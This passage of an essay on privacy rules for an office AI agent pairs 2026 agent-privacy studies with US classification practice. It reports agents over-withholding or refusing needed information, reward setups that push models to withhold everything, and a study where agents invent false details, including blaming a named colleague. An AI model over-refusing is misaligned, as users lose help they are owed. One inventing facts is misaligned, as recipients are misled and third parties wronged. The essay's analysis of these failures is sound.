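Developers often penalise only leaks, partly because it is easier. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that many simulated environments label only the information an agent shouldn't share. In its experiments, a defence trained to maximise privacy alone became overprotective. A reward that mixed privacy with helpfulness was noisy early in training, but a transition during training recovered the lost helpfulness while privacy stayed strong.

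*PrivacyAlign* (2026) compares several kinds of reward for training small models. One reward was another model's judgement, which apparently gave much more weight to leaks than to omissions. A model trained with it had the lowest leak rate of any open-weight model tested, 27.8%, but the models trained this way left out information that the task needed in 59% to 70% of cases. A reward tied to annotations of each case produced more replies that neither leaked information nor left out what the task needed.

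The researchers also tried Lan and colleagues' keyword score, which rewards usefulness as well as privacy. This score also reduced leaks largely by making models withhold useful information. So even when the score rewards usefulness, a developer still has to measure what the trained model leaves out.

Evaluations can go wrong in a similar way even when they include a measure of usefulness. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), blanket redaction scored 99.3% on an automatic measure of usefulness, while a method that considers the recipient scored only 83.5%. Redacted text can be grammatical and still contain nothing the reader needs. The researchers sensibly preferred to measure the share of authorised disclosures that survived, which was 94.1% for the method that considers the recipient.

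### How much agents withhold

Agents with no special instructions still leak more often than they withhold too much. In the stress tests by Guo and colleagues, even the most careful agent leaked far more often than it failed to finish a task. How much agents over-withhold varies a lot between models, and it often increases when people try to stop the leaks.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests involving a user's calendar, messages and other applications. Each agent had to include some items and leave others out. Two of the agents had similar leak rates for very different reasons:

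| Agent | Refused | Leaked, all requests | Leaked, requests it attempted | Included everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.7% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 18.8% | 32.4% | 44.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 mostly chose the right items. GPT-5.4 kept its overall leak rate down partly by declining requests, and when it attempted one, it leaked more than twice as often as Claude. A test that reported only the overall rate would make the two models look about equally careful.

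In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured omissions more finely. They wrote 125 workplace tasks, each normally with four facts the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't receive.

| Model | Sensitive facts leaked | Needed facts left out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5, told to withhold sensitive information | 9.0% | 19.0% |
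| GPT-5, told to weigh the roles and each fact | 9.0% | 15.1% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 5.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but nearly half of the needed facts never reached the recipient. Some of those omissions may reflect incompetence rather than caution, since an agent can't pass on a fact it failed to find. The three GPT-5 rows are better evidence because only the instructions changed between them. The general instruction to withhold sensitive information prevented about two leaks per hundred sensitive facts, but it also kept twelve of every hundred needed facts from the recipient. It lost 5.3 needed facts for each leak it prevented, which would be worthwhile if L is 9 and W is 1.

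The instruction might not be worthwhile in an office. The test has equal numbers of sensitive and needed facts, whereas most of what an office agent passes on is harmless. If needed facts outnumbered sensitive ones nine to one and the rates stayed the same, the instruction would lose about 48 needed facts for each leak it prevented. GPT-5 is an old model now, so making a habit of calculating this ratio matters more than the exact figure.

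Fu and colleagues also found that GPT-5 leaked more and conveyed less of what the recipient needed when users pressed it to be thorough or listed sources without first checking them for sensitive material. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that shares too much is at least being helpful.

A separate filter can make replies even less complete than an instruction does. Goel and Gurevych had a second model delete inappropriate items from each draft without telling it about the task. Averaged over three agents, leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of requests, but the share of replies with everything needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. Requiring the agent to name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing worked much better. Leaks among attempted requests fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of complete replies rose to 86.3%.

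Protecting information needn't make an agent less useful. In both experiments, agents lost less of the useful information when they had to think about who would read it. The guide's recipient rows show the office agent who the readers are before it starts.

An agent that is unsure can also ask the user. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and outside tools such as hotel booking services. For each value in a request, the program checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the tool should have it, then keeps it, hides it or asks the user. On ordinary tasks, an instruction to protect privacy cut one model's rate of unauthorised releases from 77% to zero, but also cut its task success from 98% to 55%. With the program, the model's rate of unauthorised releases was 5% and its task success was 98%.

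That 98% assumes that the user approves every request for a value the task requires. Real users are busy, and some say no. The program's choices among keep, ask and hide were also far from perfect, with macro F1 scores between 0.56 and 0.67. Still, the option to ask is valuable because a question usually does less harm than wrongly keeping or hiding a value, as long as the agent doesn't ask about everything.

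### Answers that are sufficient

An agent usually doesn't need to refuse a request if it can meet the recipient's need without revealing the protected fact. Xiao and colleagues built their April 2026 study around this idea, which they call information sufficiency. For example, a supervisor who receives a request for time off has to approve it and arrange cover. Neither task requires the reason, so a reply with the dates is sufficient.

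They scored each reply on privacy and usefulness. A second model read the conversation and guessed the private details, and an exact guess counted as 1, a correct guess about the general category as 0.5 and a miss as 0. Usefulness combined two ratings from 1 to 5, one for whether the reply achieved the sender's goal and one for whether it met the recipient's needs. The final score is:

(1 − average leakage) × (goal rating + recipient rating) / 10

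Because the score multiplies its two parts, an agent can't score well by saying nothing. In one example, someone asks their partner about a colleague's disciplinary case. A reply that avoids the subject by talking about new coffee machines in the break room leaks nothing, but gets the lowest possible usefulness rating. Replies that left out the private detail kept, on average, 86.6% of the usefulness of an unprotected reply.

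Evasive replies also stood out as less natural. On a five-point scale of naturalness, unprotected replies averaged 4.40, replies that omitted the detail 3.64, and vague replies 3.41. Replies with a false detail averaged 4.35, which probably explains why follow-up questions weakened them the least.

Xiao and colleagues deny that giving a false detail is deception. They argue that people may control what others learn about them, and that the recipient still gets everything needed to act. They limit the method to facts about the user and exclude medical, legal and safety matters where the truth affects the outcome. One of their examples is telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of therapy. A therapy session is a personal appointment, so that reply is vague but true, and it doesn't help justify a false one.

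The paper's example about the colleague is more damaging to its case. In the reply with a false detail, the agent tells the partner that a different, named man had the disciplinary problem. The paper's own limits forbid such false statements about other people. The example shows how easily an agent rewarded for satisfying the recipient can go from protecting its user to inventing facts.

Giving a false detail didn't always score highest, either. When friends or colleagues asked about something embarrassing, leaving it out scored 0.78 and giving a false detail scored 0.72. A brief deflection is apparently good enough when the other person has little power to insist on an answer.

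The company can use the idea of sufficiency without the lying. For each request, the agent works out what decision the recipient has to make, then looks for the least revealing true statement that lets them make it, such as "Away until 14 March". The guide's approved wording, like the "Unclassified" statement in a government guide, saves the agent from having to invent one. If no true answer is sufficient, the agent should either say that it can't discuss the matter or ask the guide owner.

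### Paired tests

A company can measure both leakage and over-refusal by testing each fact twice, once with a recipient who should get it and once with one who shouldn't. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) describes 500 pairs in which the person and the content stay the same while the recipient and the conditions change. The researchers tested the models' behaviour on 100 scenarios in which sharing is proper and 100 in which it isn't, so they could measure each mistake separately.

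Changing the recipient and the conditions together leaves one question open, because the tester can't tell which of them the model noticed. The office agent's tests should change only one thing at a time where possible:

| Fact | The agent should share it with | The agent should withhold it from |
|---|---|---|
| The price in a customer's contract | That customer's buyer | Another customer's buyer |
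| The medical reason for an absence | The employee | The supplier |
| The dates of an absence | A supplier, during the absence | The same supplier, a month afterwards |
| The name of an acquisition target | A customer, after the announcement | The same customer, the day before |

The company should then report the leak rate, which is the share of improper cases in which the agent disclosed the fact, and the over-withholding rate, which is the share of proper cases in which it refused, left the fact out or made the answer too vague to use. It should count questions to the guide owner separately, since an agent that asks about every message would otherwise score perfectly on both rates. Counting the pairs in which the agent got both cases right also helps, because an agent that always refuses or always shares gets half of the cases right but none of the pairs.

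Separate rates let the company choose an agent that suits its workload. Suppose agent A leaks on 2% of improper requests and over-withholds on 30% of proper ones, while agent B has rates of 6% and 5%. In a month with 100 improper requests and 900 proper ones, A leaks twice and over-withholds 270 times, while B leaks six times and over-withholds 45 times. If a leak is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal (L = 9, W = 1), A's mistakes have a weighted total of 288 and B's have a total of 99. A is the better choice only if a leak is more than 56 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, but a company that measured only leaks would pick A whatever the ratio.

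### Leaks too costly to trade

Some people will object that certain leaks are too serious for any amount of convenience to justify. A government can't weigh an informant's life against a hundred delayed reports. The company might feel the same about the name of its acquisition target, because one careless email could end the deal.

The objection is right for particular facts, and the threshold formula can accommodate it. If a leak is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the agent should withhold the fact whenever p, the probability of harm, is above about 0.01%, which is effectively a ban. But the ban has to be limited to specific entries. If the company applies it to everything, the agent will refuse nearly every request, because the probability of harm is never exactly zero.

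Some researchers have built a ban on leaks into the training reward. *PrivAct* (2026) gives credit for helpfulness only when nothing leaks, because simply adding the scores for helpfulness and privacy would let a model make up for small leaks by being more helpful. *Need to Know* (2026) gives any text that leaks the minimum score of −1, however useful it is, and gives a text without leaks credit for the essential information it keeps.

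Even under these rewards, a model that is unsure whether a fact is private risks losing credit by withholding it. Suppose the credit rises from 0 to 1 in proportion to the essential facts included, and length doesn't matter. The model has included four facts and is considering a fifth. If the fifth is essential, leaving it out lowers the score by 0.2. If it is private, including it turns a score of 1 into −1, a loss of 2. The model should therefore withhold the fact when p, the probability that it is private, is above 0.2/2.2, or about 9%. With ten facts instead of five, the threshold drops to about 5% because each fact earns less credit. A developer who intended a strict ban may be surprised that the rewards create a threshold and that it depends on the number of facts.

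The company would do better to state a maximum leak rate for its most dangerous entries, reject every agent that exceeds it, and choose the remaining agent that over-withholds least. Checking the leak rate takes a lot of tests. After fifty cases without a leak, the true rate could still be almost 6%, and it takes about 300 leak-free cases to rule out a rate above 1%. If even 1% is too high, testing won't show whether the agent is safe enough, and it shouldn't have access to the deal list.

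Withholding information can also be catastrophic. If the company has decided that no benefit could ever justify disclosing medical information, its AI agent will refuse to tell a paramedic about a collapsed employee's allergies.

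## Different answers to the same question

A supplier asks the office agent when the project's manager will be back, and the agent answers "14 March". The next morning, a second supplier asks whether the manager is still away, and the agent replies that it can't discuss staff. The second answer is wrong, because both suppliers are planning deliveries for the project and the guide allows the agent to give them the date. Nobody will notice the mistake unless the suppliers talk to each other.

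Government classifiers contradict each other too. Two guides may give the same item different levels, or two people may read the same guide differently. A single writer may also protect a fact on page 2 of a report and leave it unprotected on page 9. Finding the cause before changing anything is worthwhile, because a clearer entry won't help staff who are using another department's guide.

### Guides that disagree

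In January 2008 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, finished a review of their classification guides. ODNI didn't release the review, but the FAS newsletter Secrecy News obtained a copy. Its article *U.S. Intelligence Agencies Rethink Classification Policy* (2008) quotes the finding that there was "no common understanding of classification levels" among the guides, and no consistent guidance on what counts as damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. The review covered eight agencies, according to Center for Effective Government's *Problems Disclosed on Classification Procedures at Intelligence Agencies* (2008). The agencies had no shared vocabulary, and they classified information for different lengths of time without explaining why. When staff worked across agencies, it was often unclear whose guide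 took precedence.

The review was a first step towards a single guide for all the agencies. ODNI tried to create one that year and again in 2015, and failed both times. The *DNI Supplemental Study* (2017), which ODNI sent to ISOO, attributes the failures to differences in how the agencies protect information, what classification levels they assign, who has authority over each kind of work, and what they may show to foreign governments. These differences appeared in intelligence from human sources, intercepted signals, and imagery and mapping.

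One of those reasons is nearly circular, because a common guide was supposed to remove the differences in levels. The others are more convincing. Suppose two agencies learn that a foreign ship has left port, one from a satellite photograph and the other from a sailor on board. Both have the same fact, but the second agency could lose its source if the fact were published. The 2008 reviewers had recommended that officials specify whether an item is sensitive because of its content, its source, the method of analysis, or the date or place of collection. Such explanations would at least have shown which differences between guides were deliberate.

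Reforms can also create differences between agencies that carry them out at different speeds. By June 2017, ODNI and two other agencies had removed the Confidential level from their main guides, and the CIA had promised to do so in future revisions. Two more agencies wanted time to study how removing it would affect contractors and information sharing. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO, 2017), which runs America's spy satellites, produced very little Confidential information itself but still used the level when other organisations' guidance required it.

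A company can end up with two guides as easily as a government can. Suppose the purchase goes through, and the new subsidiary has its own office agent and sensitivity guide. When the subsidiary had fifteen employees, they all agreed that the team could know why somebody was off sick, and that rule is still in the guide. The two firms then set up a joint project, and the subsidiary's agent tells everyone on it about the manager's knee. The agent followed its guide, but the manager never agreed to that rule.

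### Documents that contradict themselves

In a 2006 audit, GAO examined 111 documents that five offices under the Secretary of Defense had recently classified. The auditors questioned the classification decisions in 29 of them, or 26%. In 16 documents, they doubted that everything marked as classified met the criteria. In 10, similar information seemed to be treated inconsistently, and in 5, the stated reason for classification didn't seem to match the contents. They had more than one question about some documents.

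When a document marks a fact as secret in one paragraph but not in another, one of the paragraphs is marked incorrectly. Either the fact is secret and the second paragraph reveals it, or it isn't secret and the first paragraph is over-classified.

GAO asked the offices to explain their decisions and received answers about 17 of the 29 documents. For 13 of those, GAO had asked whether all of the marked information needed its classification. The offices agreed that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth should drop from Secret to Confidential. They gave no opinion on three, and presumably stood by their markings on the other four. So the offices changed their decisions in nearly half of these cases when asked a specific question, which suggests that the original decisions were careless at least as often as they were principled.

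The auditors also found marking errors in 93 documents, or 84%. Many of the errors were clerical, such as a missing date, and unrelated to whether the information was sensitive. But 42% of the documents lacked required details about their sources. Without those details, a reviewer who finds two contradictory markings can't tell whether they came from two guides or from one person's mistake.

None of these percentages applies to the Pentagon as a whole, because the sample wasn't representative. GAO obtained everything the five offices reported classifying over 21 months, but it chose those offices partly because ISOO had rarely inspected that part of the department.

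The office agent can copy the auditors' method. After writing a draft, it should find every mention of each protected item, including those in the subject line and attachments, and check that it has treated all mentions of the same item alike. If the summary gives only "away until 14 March" but the attached project plan has a row called "cover for knee surgery", the reader can still learn about the surgery.

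### Measuring how far reviewers agree

To find out how consistently people apply one guide, a company can give two reviewers the same passages and compare their answers. Suppose they judge 100 passages:

| | B protects | B releases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protects | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A releases | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 passages, which sounds good. But each reviewer protects 30% of the passages, so they would often agree even if they chose at random. Both would protect a passage 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both would release it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, which makes chance agreement 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

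kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the usual scale, which *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) sets out, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. These labels are a convention, and whether 0.52 is good enough depends on what happens to the 20 disputed passages.

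Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is rare. The people who labelled the app reviews agreed 95% of the time on average, yet their kappa suggested only moderate agreement. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* says kappa is not meaningful in such cases and recommends reporting it with the percentage of agreement and a measure such as Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. The labellers' AC1 was 0.945.

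For sensitive information, though, the low number may be the useful one. Suppose two reviewers both protect 2 passages out of 100, both release 94, and disagree on the other 4, with each protecting 2 that the other releases. They agree on 96% of passages, AC1 is also about 0.96, and kappa is 0.48. Yet each reviewer protected four passages, and the other protected only two of those. A company that mainly wants to know whether its staff recognise secrets should pay more attention to kappa than to percent agreement or AC1, or report that the reviewers agreed on half of what each one protected.

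GAO's audit shows why the correction for chance matters. Two analysts independently checked each document against a list of 16 items. Their answers matched on over 90% of the items, and a third analyst settled the rest. About 12 or 13 items applied to each document, for a total of roughly 1,400 checks, and the analysts recorded 213 marking errors. If each error was one failed check, about 85% of the checks passed, and two people who passed items at random at that rate would agree 74% of the time. A match of 90% then gives a kappa of about 0.6. That is respectable, but most of the items were matters such as whether a date was present, which are easier to judge than damage.

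### What trained reviewers do

Nobody seems to have published a large test in which trained government classifiers apply the same guide to the same passages. The closest evidence comes from lawyers who review documents for public release. Baron, Sayed and Oard (2020), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, had two attorneys with expertise in the Freedom of Information Act review 447 paragraphs from Elena Kagan's White House files. The attorneys judged whether each paragraph fell under an exemption that lets agencies withhold their internal deliberations before a decision. Both would have withheld the same 160 paragraphs and released the same 212, so they agreed on 83%. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.67.

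The attorneys disagreed on 75 paragraphs, or one in six. In 69 of those, the second attorney wanted to withhold the paragraph and the first didn't. Many of the disputed paragraphs were in "talking points", the notes that officials take into public appearances, and courts had reached conflicting decisions about whether the exemption covers those. When the attorneys met, they settled all 75 cases, largely because many of them depended on that one unanswered question, and they withheld 62 of the paragraphs.

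Baron and colleagues made the task easier by having the attorneys ignore a further test in American law, which requires agencies to ask whether disclosure would foreseeably cause harm. A classifier can't ignore harm, and people probably disagree more about harm than about categories.

Agreement was much lower in *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020), where three people read an introduction to litigation involving the agrochemical company Monsanto, attended a workshop, and labelled 1,073 sentences from the case. They were unanimous on 65.88% of the sentences, and pairs of labellers agreed 77% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was only 0.33 because most sentences weren't sensitive, so the labellers would often have agreed by chance. The low score may reflect the labellers' lack of expertise or the difficulty of judging single sentences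 without the rest of the document.

Training might help, but agencies haven't always provided much of it. In 2006, GAO found that courses at 8 of 19 Pentagon organisations left out basic principles of classification, and that 14 didn't test whether students had understood. IC IG, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, later noted that five of six inspectors' reports found that training didn't adequately prepare derivative classifiers for their decisions.

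### How an agent contradicts itself

An agent can also give different answers about the same case. This happened with the models that labelled documents for Thornton and colleagues, who also cite research in which small changes to a prompt altered a model's judgement of what was proper to share.

In the CIMemories test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, GPT-5's violations rose from 9.6% to 25.1% when it wrote every message five times. If it had leaked the same facts every time, the figure would have stayed at 9.6%. If every fact had had the same independent chance of leaking in each attempt, the figure would have reached about 40% (1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵). The actual result is roughly halfway between, so GPT-5's leaks were partly consistent and partly random. A company that tested it once would have found fewer than two-fifths of the facts that leaked over five attempts.

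Newer agents are still inconsistent. Guo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of tasks when run once, and on 46.0% at least once in five runs. So on at least 13.5% of tasks, the same agent with the same instructions sometimes leaked and sometimes didn't.

Models with the same leak rate can still disagree about which facts to share. In the tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, leak rates over five attempts ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B both leaked 44.4%. Those two could have leaked exactly the same facts or entirely different ones, so their decisions could match on anywhere from 11% to 100% of the facts. If a company replaces its agent's model and the leak rate stays the same, many people may still get different answers from before.

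Training can reduce the variation. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26% of facts over five attempts after 48 tasks, while a trained version stayed below 5%. To score that low, a model has to avoid occasional leaks as well as frequent ones, but it could do this by withholding everything.

The office agent's test could use 50 questions that the guide owners have already answered, each asked in four wordings, with five runs of each wording. "When is the manager back?" and "Is the manager still off?" should produce the same date. The company can then count how many questions get the same answer all 20 times, and how many get the owner's answer all 20 times. It should also have a second person answer the 50 questions from the guide. If that person and the owner reach a kappa of only 0.6, the entries are probably unclear, and an answer that differs from one of theirs is weak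 evidence that the agent is at fault.

### What other agents have already said

An agent's answer may also depend on what it has just read from other agents. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a discussion site like Reddit with 2,533 agents running three OpenAI models. Each agent had a private file on an invented human user, containing about 97 details on average. Over 25 simulated days the agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies, and nobody asked them to reveal anything. A reply leaked private information 12.8% of the time when the reply before it had leaked, and 1.6% of the time when it hadn't.

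Priyanshu and colleagues interpret this eightfold difference as social contagion, though their paper also gives a figure of 5.1 times. But the subject of the conversation could explain some of the difference, perhaps most of it. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in communities about technical topics to over 16% in one for introductions, where people are expected to talk about themselves. Suppose 5% of replies are in a community where 16% leak, the rest are in communities where 1% leak, and no agent influences any other. A reply would still leak 7.9% of the time after a leak and 1.6% of the time after a clean reply, which is nearly a fivefold difference.

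The cause hardly matters to the person whose details leak, because the agent still treats the same fact differently in different places. In a second experiment, the researchers put single agents into a frozen copy of the site, sometimes with added posts that made disclosure look normal. An instruction not to disclose private information helped some models more than others. It reduced leaking posts from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. A language model judged what counted as a leak, and the researchers regard their totals as an upper bound.

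The office equivalent is a message thread in which a colleague's agent has already written "hope the knee is better". The company's agent should not confirm the knee problem, just as it would not confirm a press rumour about an acquisition.

### Consistent mistakes

Secrecy News objected that the 2008 review assumed consistency is good in itself. The newsletter called consistency "at most a secondary virtue" and argued that a badly justified policy does less harm if people apply it inconsistently. Its example was the secrecy of intelligence budgets.

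Making an agent more consistent can also make it leak more. For example, a company could ask the model five times and follow the majority answer. If the model leaks a certain fact 20% of the time and the runs are independent, voting cuts the rate to about 6%. If it leaks another fact 60% of the time, voting also makes the agent more predictable, but by raising the rate to about 68%.

The objection is weaker as a reason to tolerate inconsistency. When staff apply a bad entry erratically, people get the information if they happen to ask the right person, whether or not they need it. The entry also stays in the guide longer, because people who can get around it have no reason to complain. And some entries, such as the standard reply about acquisitions, protect nothing unless everyone follows them. So the guide owner should check that an entry is right before requiring everyone to follow it,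 and an entry like the one on acquisitions is right only if it has everyone use the same wording.

### A shared core

In June 2017, after its two failures, ODNI issued common guidance on a narrower subject, intelligence budgets and financial management. The guidance set uniform levels for similar financial information and minimum levels of protection for work that all the agencies did. Each agency could refer to it directly or copy it into its own guide.

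A few months earlier, NRO, the spy satellite agency, had said that a common guide for non-operational subjects would make inconsistent decisions less likely and give agencies a foundation for more detailed guides of their own. But it also said that the common guide had to be broad enough to apply everywhere and still specific enough to be useful, and that each agency needed some latitude. NRO alone had more than 50 guides, so a common guide wouldn't replace the detailed ones.

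For the company and its subsidiary, the core could cover medical information, contract prices and possible acquisitions, and each firm could have an annex for its own products and customers. An annex may add entries but shouldn't change a core entry unless that entry's owner agrees. ODNI's minimum levels would be a poor model here, for the same reason DoD bans the phrase "at a minimum". Both agents should read the core from one place, because a copy would stay the same when the core changed.

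A common guide might also adopt the strictest rule in any of the old guides, because that is the easiest compromise for officials who fear leaks. The subsidiary's staff would then lose an arrangement they had chosen and liked. The core could keep that arrangement as an exception for employees who have agreed to it, which would protect the project's manager without changing anything for those employees.

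### Items with two owners

A shared core doesn't settle who decides when an item concerns two departments. If the acquisition target is also a customer, the head of sales has an entry on the prices it pays and the finance director has one on the acquisition. Both entries could apply to a single email about a discount for that customer.

The simplest arrangement is to give each item of information one owner, who must consult anyone else whose work the item affects. The owner of information about a person should be at the firm that employs them, so the parent company's rule would have applied to information about the manager's knee wherever the manager was working. If two entries conflict, the agent should tell both owners and follow the stricter entry until they resolve the conflict.

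Owners also have to be able to find each other's entries. In October 2005 the Pentagon's central index covered an estimated 1,400 guides, although 17 organisations alone estimated that they had 2,243. Someone could therefore have already made a decision even if an official searched the index and found nothing. A company with two guides can avoid this by searching them before it approves each new entry.

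Coordination takes staff time, which is often scarce. ODNI (2022) reported that it had ended a programme for placing classification specialists because it was short of staff. It still ran classes and reviews that focused on the most common errors, which is probably the better use of a small team.

### A bank of decided cases

Neither a core guide nor a single owner would have helped the two attorneys with the talking points. They had the same rule and read it differently. What would have helped was a record that somebody had already decided the question, and a company can keep such a record for its agent and its staff:

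| Question | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier planning a delivery asks if the manager is "still off" | Give the return date | The supplier needs it, and the date doesn't reveal the cause |
| The facilities team asks whether the manager will need a desk near the lift | Pass the question to the manager | Either answer says something about the manager's health |
| A customer asks if a competitor "pays full price like us" | Decline to discuss other customers | The list price is open, but who pays it isn't |

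Each case should also name the guide entry it interprets, the owner who decided it and the date. The recipient and purpose matter as much as the wording, since the supplier's question would deserve a different answer if a recruiter asked it. The agent can search the bank of cases along with the guide, and the company can reword the same cases to test whether the agent answers consistently. The cases should use invented names so that the bank doesn't become another store of secrets.

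A bank of cases fixes fewer contradictions between guides than a shared core does, because each firm's cases interpret its own entries. It is better at resolving differences between readers, and it takes little work to start. But cases accumulate, and with several hundred, the agent can probably find a similar case to support either answer to any question. If several cases depend on the same point, the owner should add that point to the entry and delete the cases it makes unnecessary. If a case contradicts an entry, the agent should ask the owner and withhold the item in the meantime.

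The company can look for disputes instead of waiting for them to come up. To label their test data, Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each fact ten times in each of three roles, much like the characters that Guo and colleagues used, and kept a label only when all thirty answers agreed. A company can test its own questions the same way and send the owner those that get conflicting answers. The owner should also see a random selection of the questions with unanimous answers, because the model can be wrong even when its answers all agree.

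## Reviewing, correcting and retiring entries

An owner who finds a wrong entry has to correct it and make sure the agent stops following the old version. Many other entries are correct when written but go out of date. The warehouse moves, the manager comes back to work, or a customer publishes the price it pays, and the guide still protects facts that are no longer secret.

### How governments correct a decision

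An end date is the easiest correction to make, because the official sets it once, when making the decision. According to ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*, American officials chose ten years or less for 66% of original decisions in fiscal year 2017, up from 30% the year before, probably because secrets are expensive to keep. But in ISOO's *2022 Annual Report to the President* (2023), 8 of 66 sampled guides had faults in their end dates or events. In 2012 the Department of Energy replaced some "erratic declassification events" with fixed dates, according to an announcement reproduced in Price (2012), *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews*.

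A declassification date also doesn't guarantee release. Agencies review records when they reach 25 years old and may exempt whatever still looks sensitive. In fiscal year 2017, they declassified 55% of the pages they reviewed at that age. ISOO thought the reviewers were following their instructions correctly, but that the instructions were too cautious.

As another safeguard, DoD requires officials to review each guide at least once every five years, and sooner if the policy or the project changes significantly. The review date goes on the cover even if the official changed nothing, so readers can tell whether the guide was reviewed recently. An official with many guides should review a fifth of them each year.

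Interim guidance, issued as a memorandum, covers decisions that can't wait for a new edition of the guide. The memorandum must use the same table as a full guide, and it needs the official's signature and the usual coordination with other offices. It must be moved into a guide within one year, which keeps decisions from piling up in memos that only some staff have.

After a leak, the official must re-evaluate the classification immediately. The information may no longer be sensitive, or so many people may know it that further protection is unrealistic. Otherwise it keeps its classification level or, rarely, gets a higher one. The official also considers countermeasures, such as changing a plan or a design, and may start on them before finishing the assessment. If the radar's range leaks, changing the radar will probably help more than changing the marking.

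People with authorised access can formally challenge a classification they believe in good faith to be wrong. An impartial official or panel must respond. A challenger who loses can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which also hears appeals from members of the public who have asked for a document's release.

### Three reviews of every guide

Agencies were slow to follow these rules. ISOO's *2008 Report to the President* found that agencies had not updated 67% of the guides in use within the previous five years, though the rules already required it. The Federation of American Scientists reasonably concluded that agencies were applying outdated restrictions to new information, although an old guide may still be right. The share of guides not updated within five years fell to 46% a year later, according to ISOO's *2009 Report to the President*.

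Obama's order then added a periodic review of all classification guidance, with a report to ISOO. There have been three so far:

| Review | Agencies | Guides at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 25 | 3,103 | 869 cancelled or consolidated |
| 2017 | 21 | 2,865 | 221 cancelled, 533 consolidated, 14 written; 2,154 in use at the end |
| 2022 | 18 | 2,460 | 2,116 in use at the end |

In each of the first two reviews, agencies cancelled or merged more than a quarter of their guides, but mostly removed ones that nobody needed. The Federation of American Scientists called the 2017 review essentially housekeeping, because most of the cancelled guides covered programmes that had ended or technologies no longer in use. The Navy went from 936 guides to 421. Removing unneeded guides was still worthwhile, since nobody can use a cancelled guide to justify a new secret. The total number of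 guides then rose again, from 2,154 at the end of the 2017 review to 2,460 at the start of the next.

There is less evidence that officials reconsidered the decisions inside the guides. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022) reports that the number of guides fell from 2,139 to 1,810, but the department lengthened only three classification periods and shortened one. ODNI's *Fundamental Classification Guidance Review for Fiscal Year 2022* (2022) describes a review of 45 guides that changed none of them. However, ODNI had eliminated 58 guides and created 26 over the previous five years, so it made some corrections outside the formal review.

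Reviewers also found gaps. The American military command for Europe discovered some of its information systems had no classification guidance, and the department as a whole decided it needed 11 new guides.

Inspectors general sampled 472 guides in 2013 and 2016. CIGIE reports that at four of the five agencies, most guides lacked required elements, such as how to challenge a decision and whom to contact. At the fifth, the Department of Homeland Security, all eight sampled guides complied. Pentagon policy didn't require guides to encourage challenges or explain how to make one, but the 2025 manual does require a paragraph on the process.

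The inspectors' visits also show why an agency's own account of a review needs checking. The 2012 announcement listed the Environmental Protection Agency's first classification guide as a highlight. In 2013 the agency's inspectors found that it had no approved guide, although it had classified seven documents over seven years. In 2016 it was still waiting for its administrator to approve one. When ISOO returned to agencies it had inspected, it found that they had dealt with only 39% of the problems it had reported.

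### How often people object

Formal challenges rose from 275 in fiscal year 2007 to 436 in 2008. ISOO still thought this was too few, because most people with access to classified information didn't know they could challenge its classification. There were 954 challenges in 2016 and 721 in 2017. Three of the 721 came from the six main intelligence agencies.

That is about one challenge for every 68,000 derivative decisions in 2017. The count leaves out disputes that people settled informally, which may be most of them. But ODNI received no formal challenges between its 2017 and 2022 reviews, while its own checks found marking errors in 56% to 90% of sampled files each year. Marking errors aren't the same as wrong decisions, and ODNI attributes part of the increase to stricter checking. Even so, I suspect that its staff had reasons to file challenges but didn't use the process.

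Agencies upheld the original decision in 638 of the 721 cases and overturned it at least partly in 58, or 8%. These figures don't measure how often classification decisions are correct, because few people challenge anything and those who do may pick unusual cases. When GAO questioned 13 decisions at the Pentagon, the offices responsible changed six. If 3.5% of derivative decisions were over-classified, 1.7 million would need correcting, and each of the 58 successful challenges would have to correct nearly 30,000 of them. A challenge to a guide entry might correct that many, but a challenge to a single report won't.

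The appeals panel has a large backlog. In fiscal year 2022 it decided 21 appeals from people seeking the release of documents, closed ten others and received 19 new ones. This reduced the backlog by 12, to a little over 1,200, which would take about a century to clear at that pace. ISOO notes that six people filed nearly 80% of the outstanding appeals. More than half were filed because an agency failed to answer the original request within a year.

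### A procedure for the sensitivity guide

The company needs the same corrections in a form that a few busy managers will actually use.

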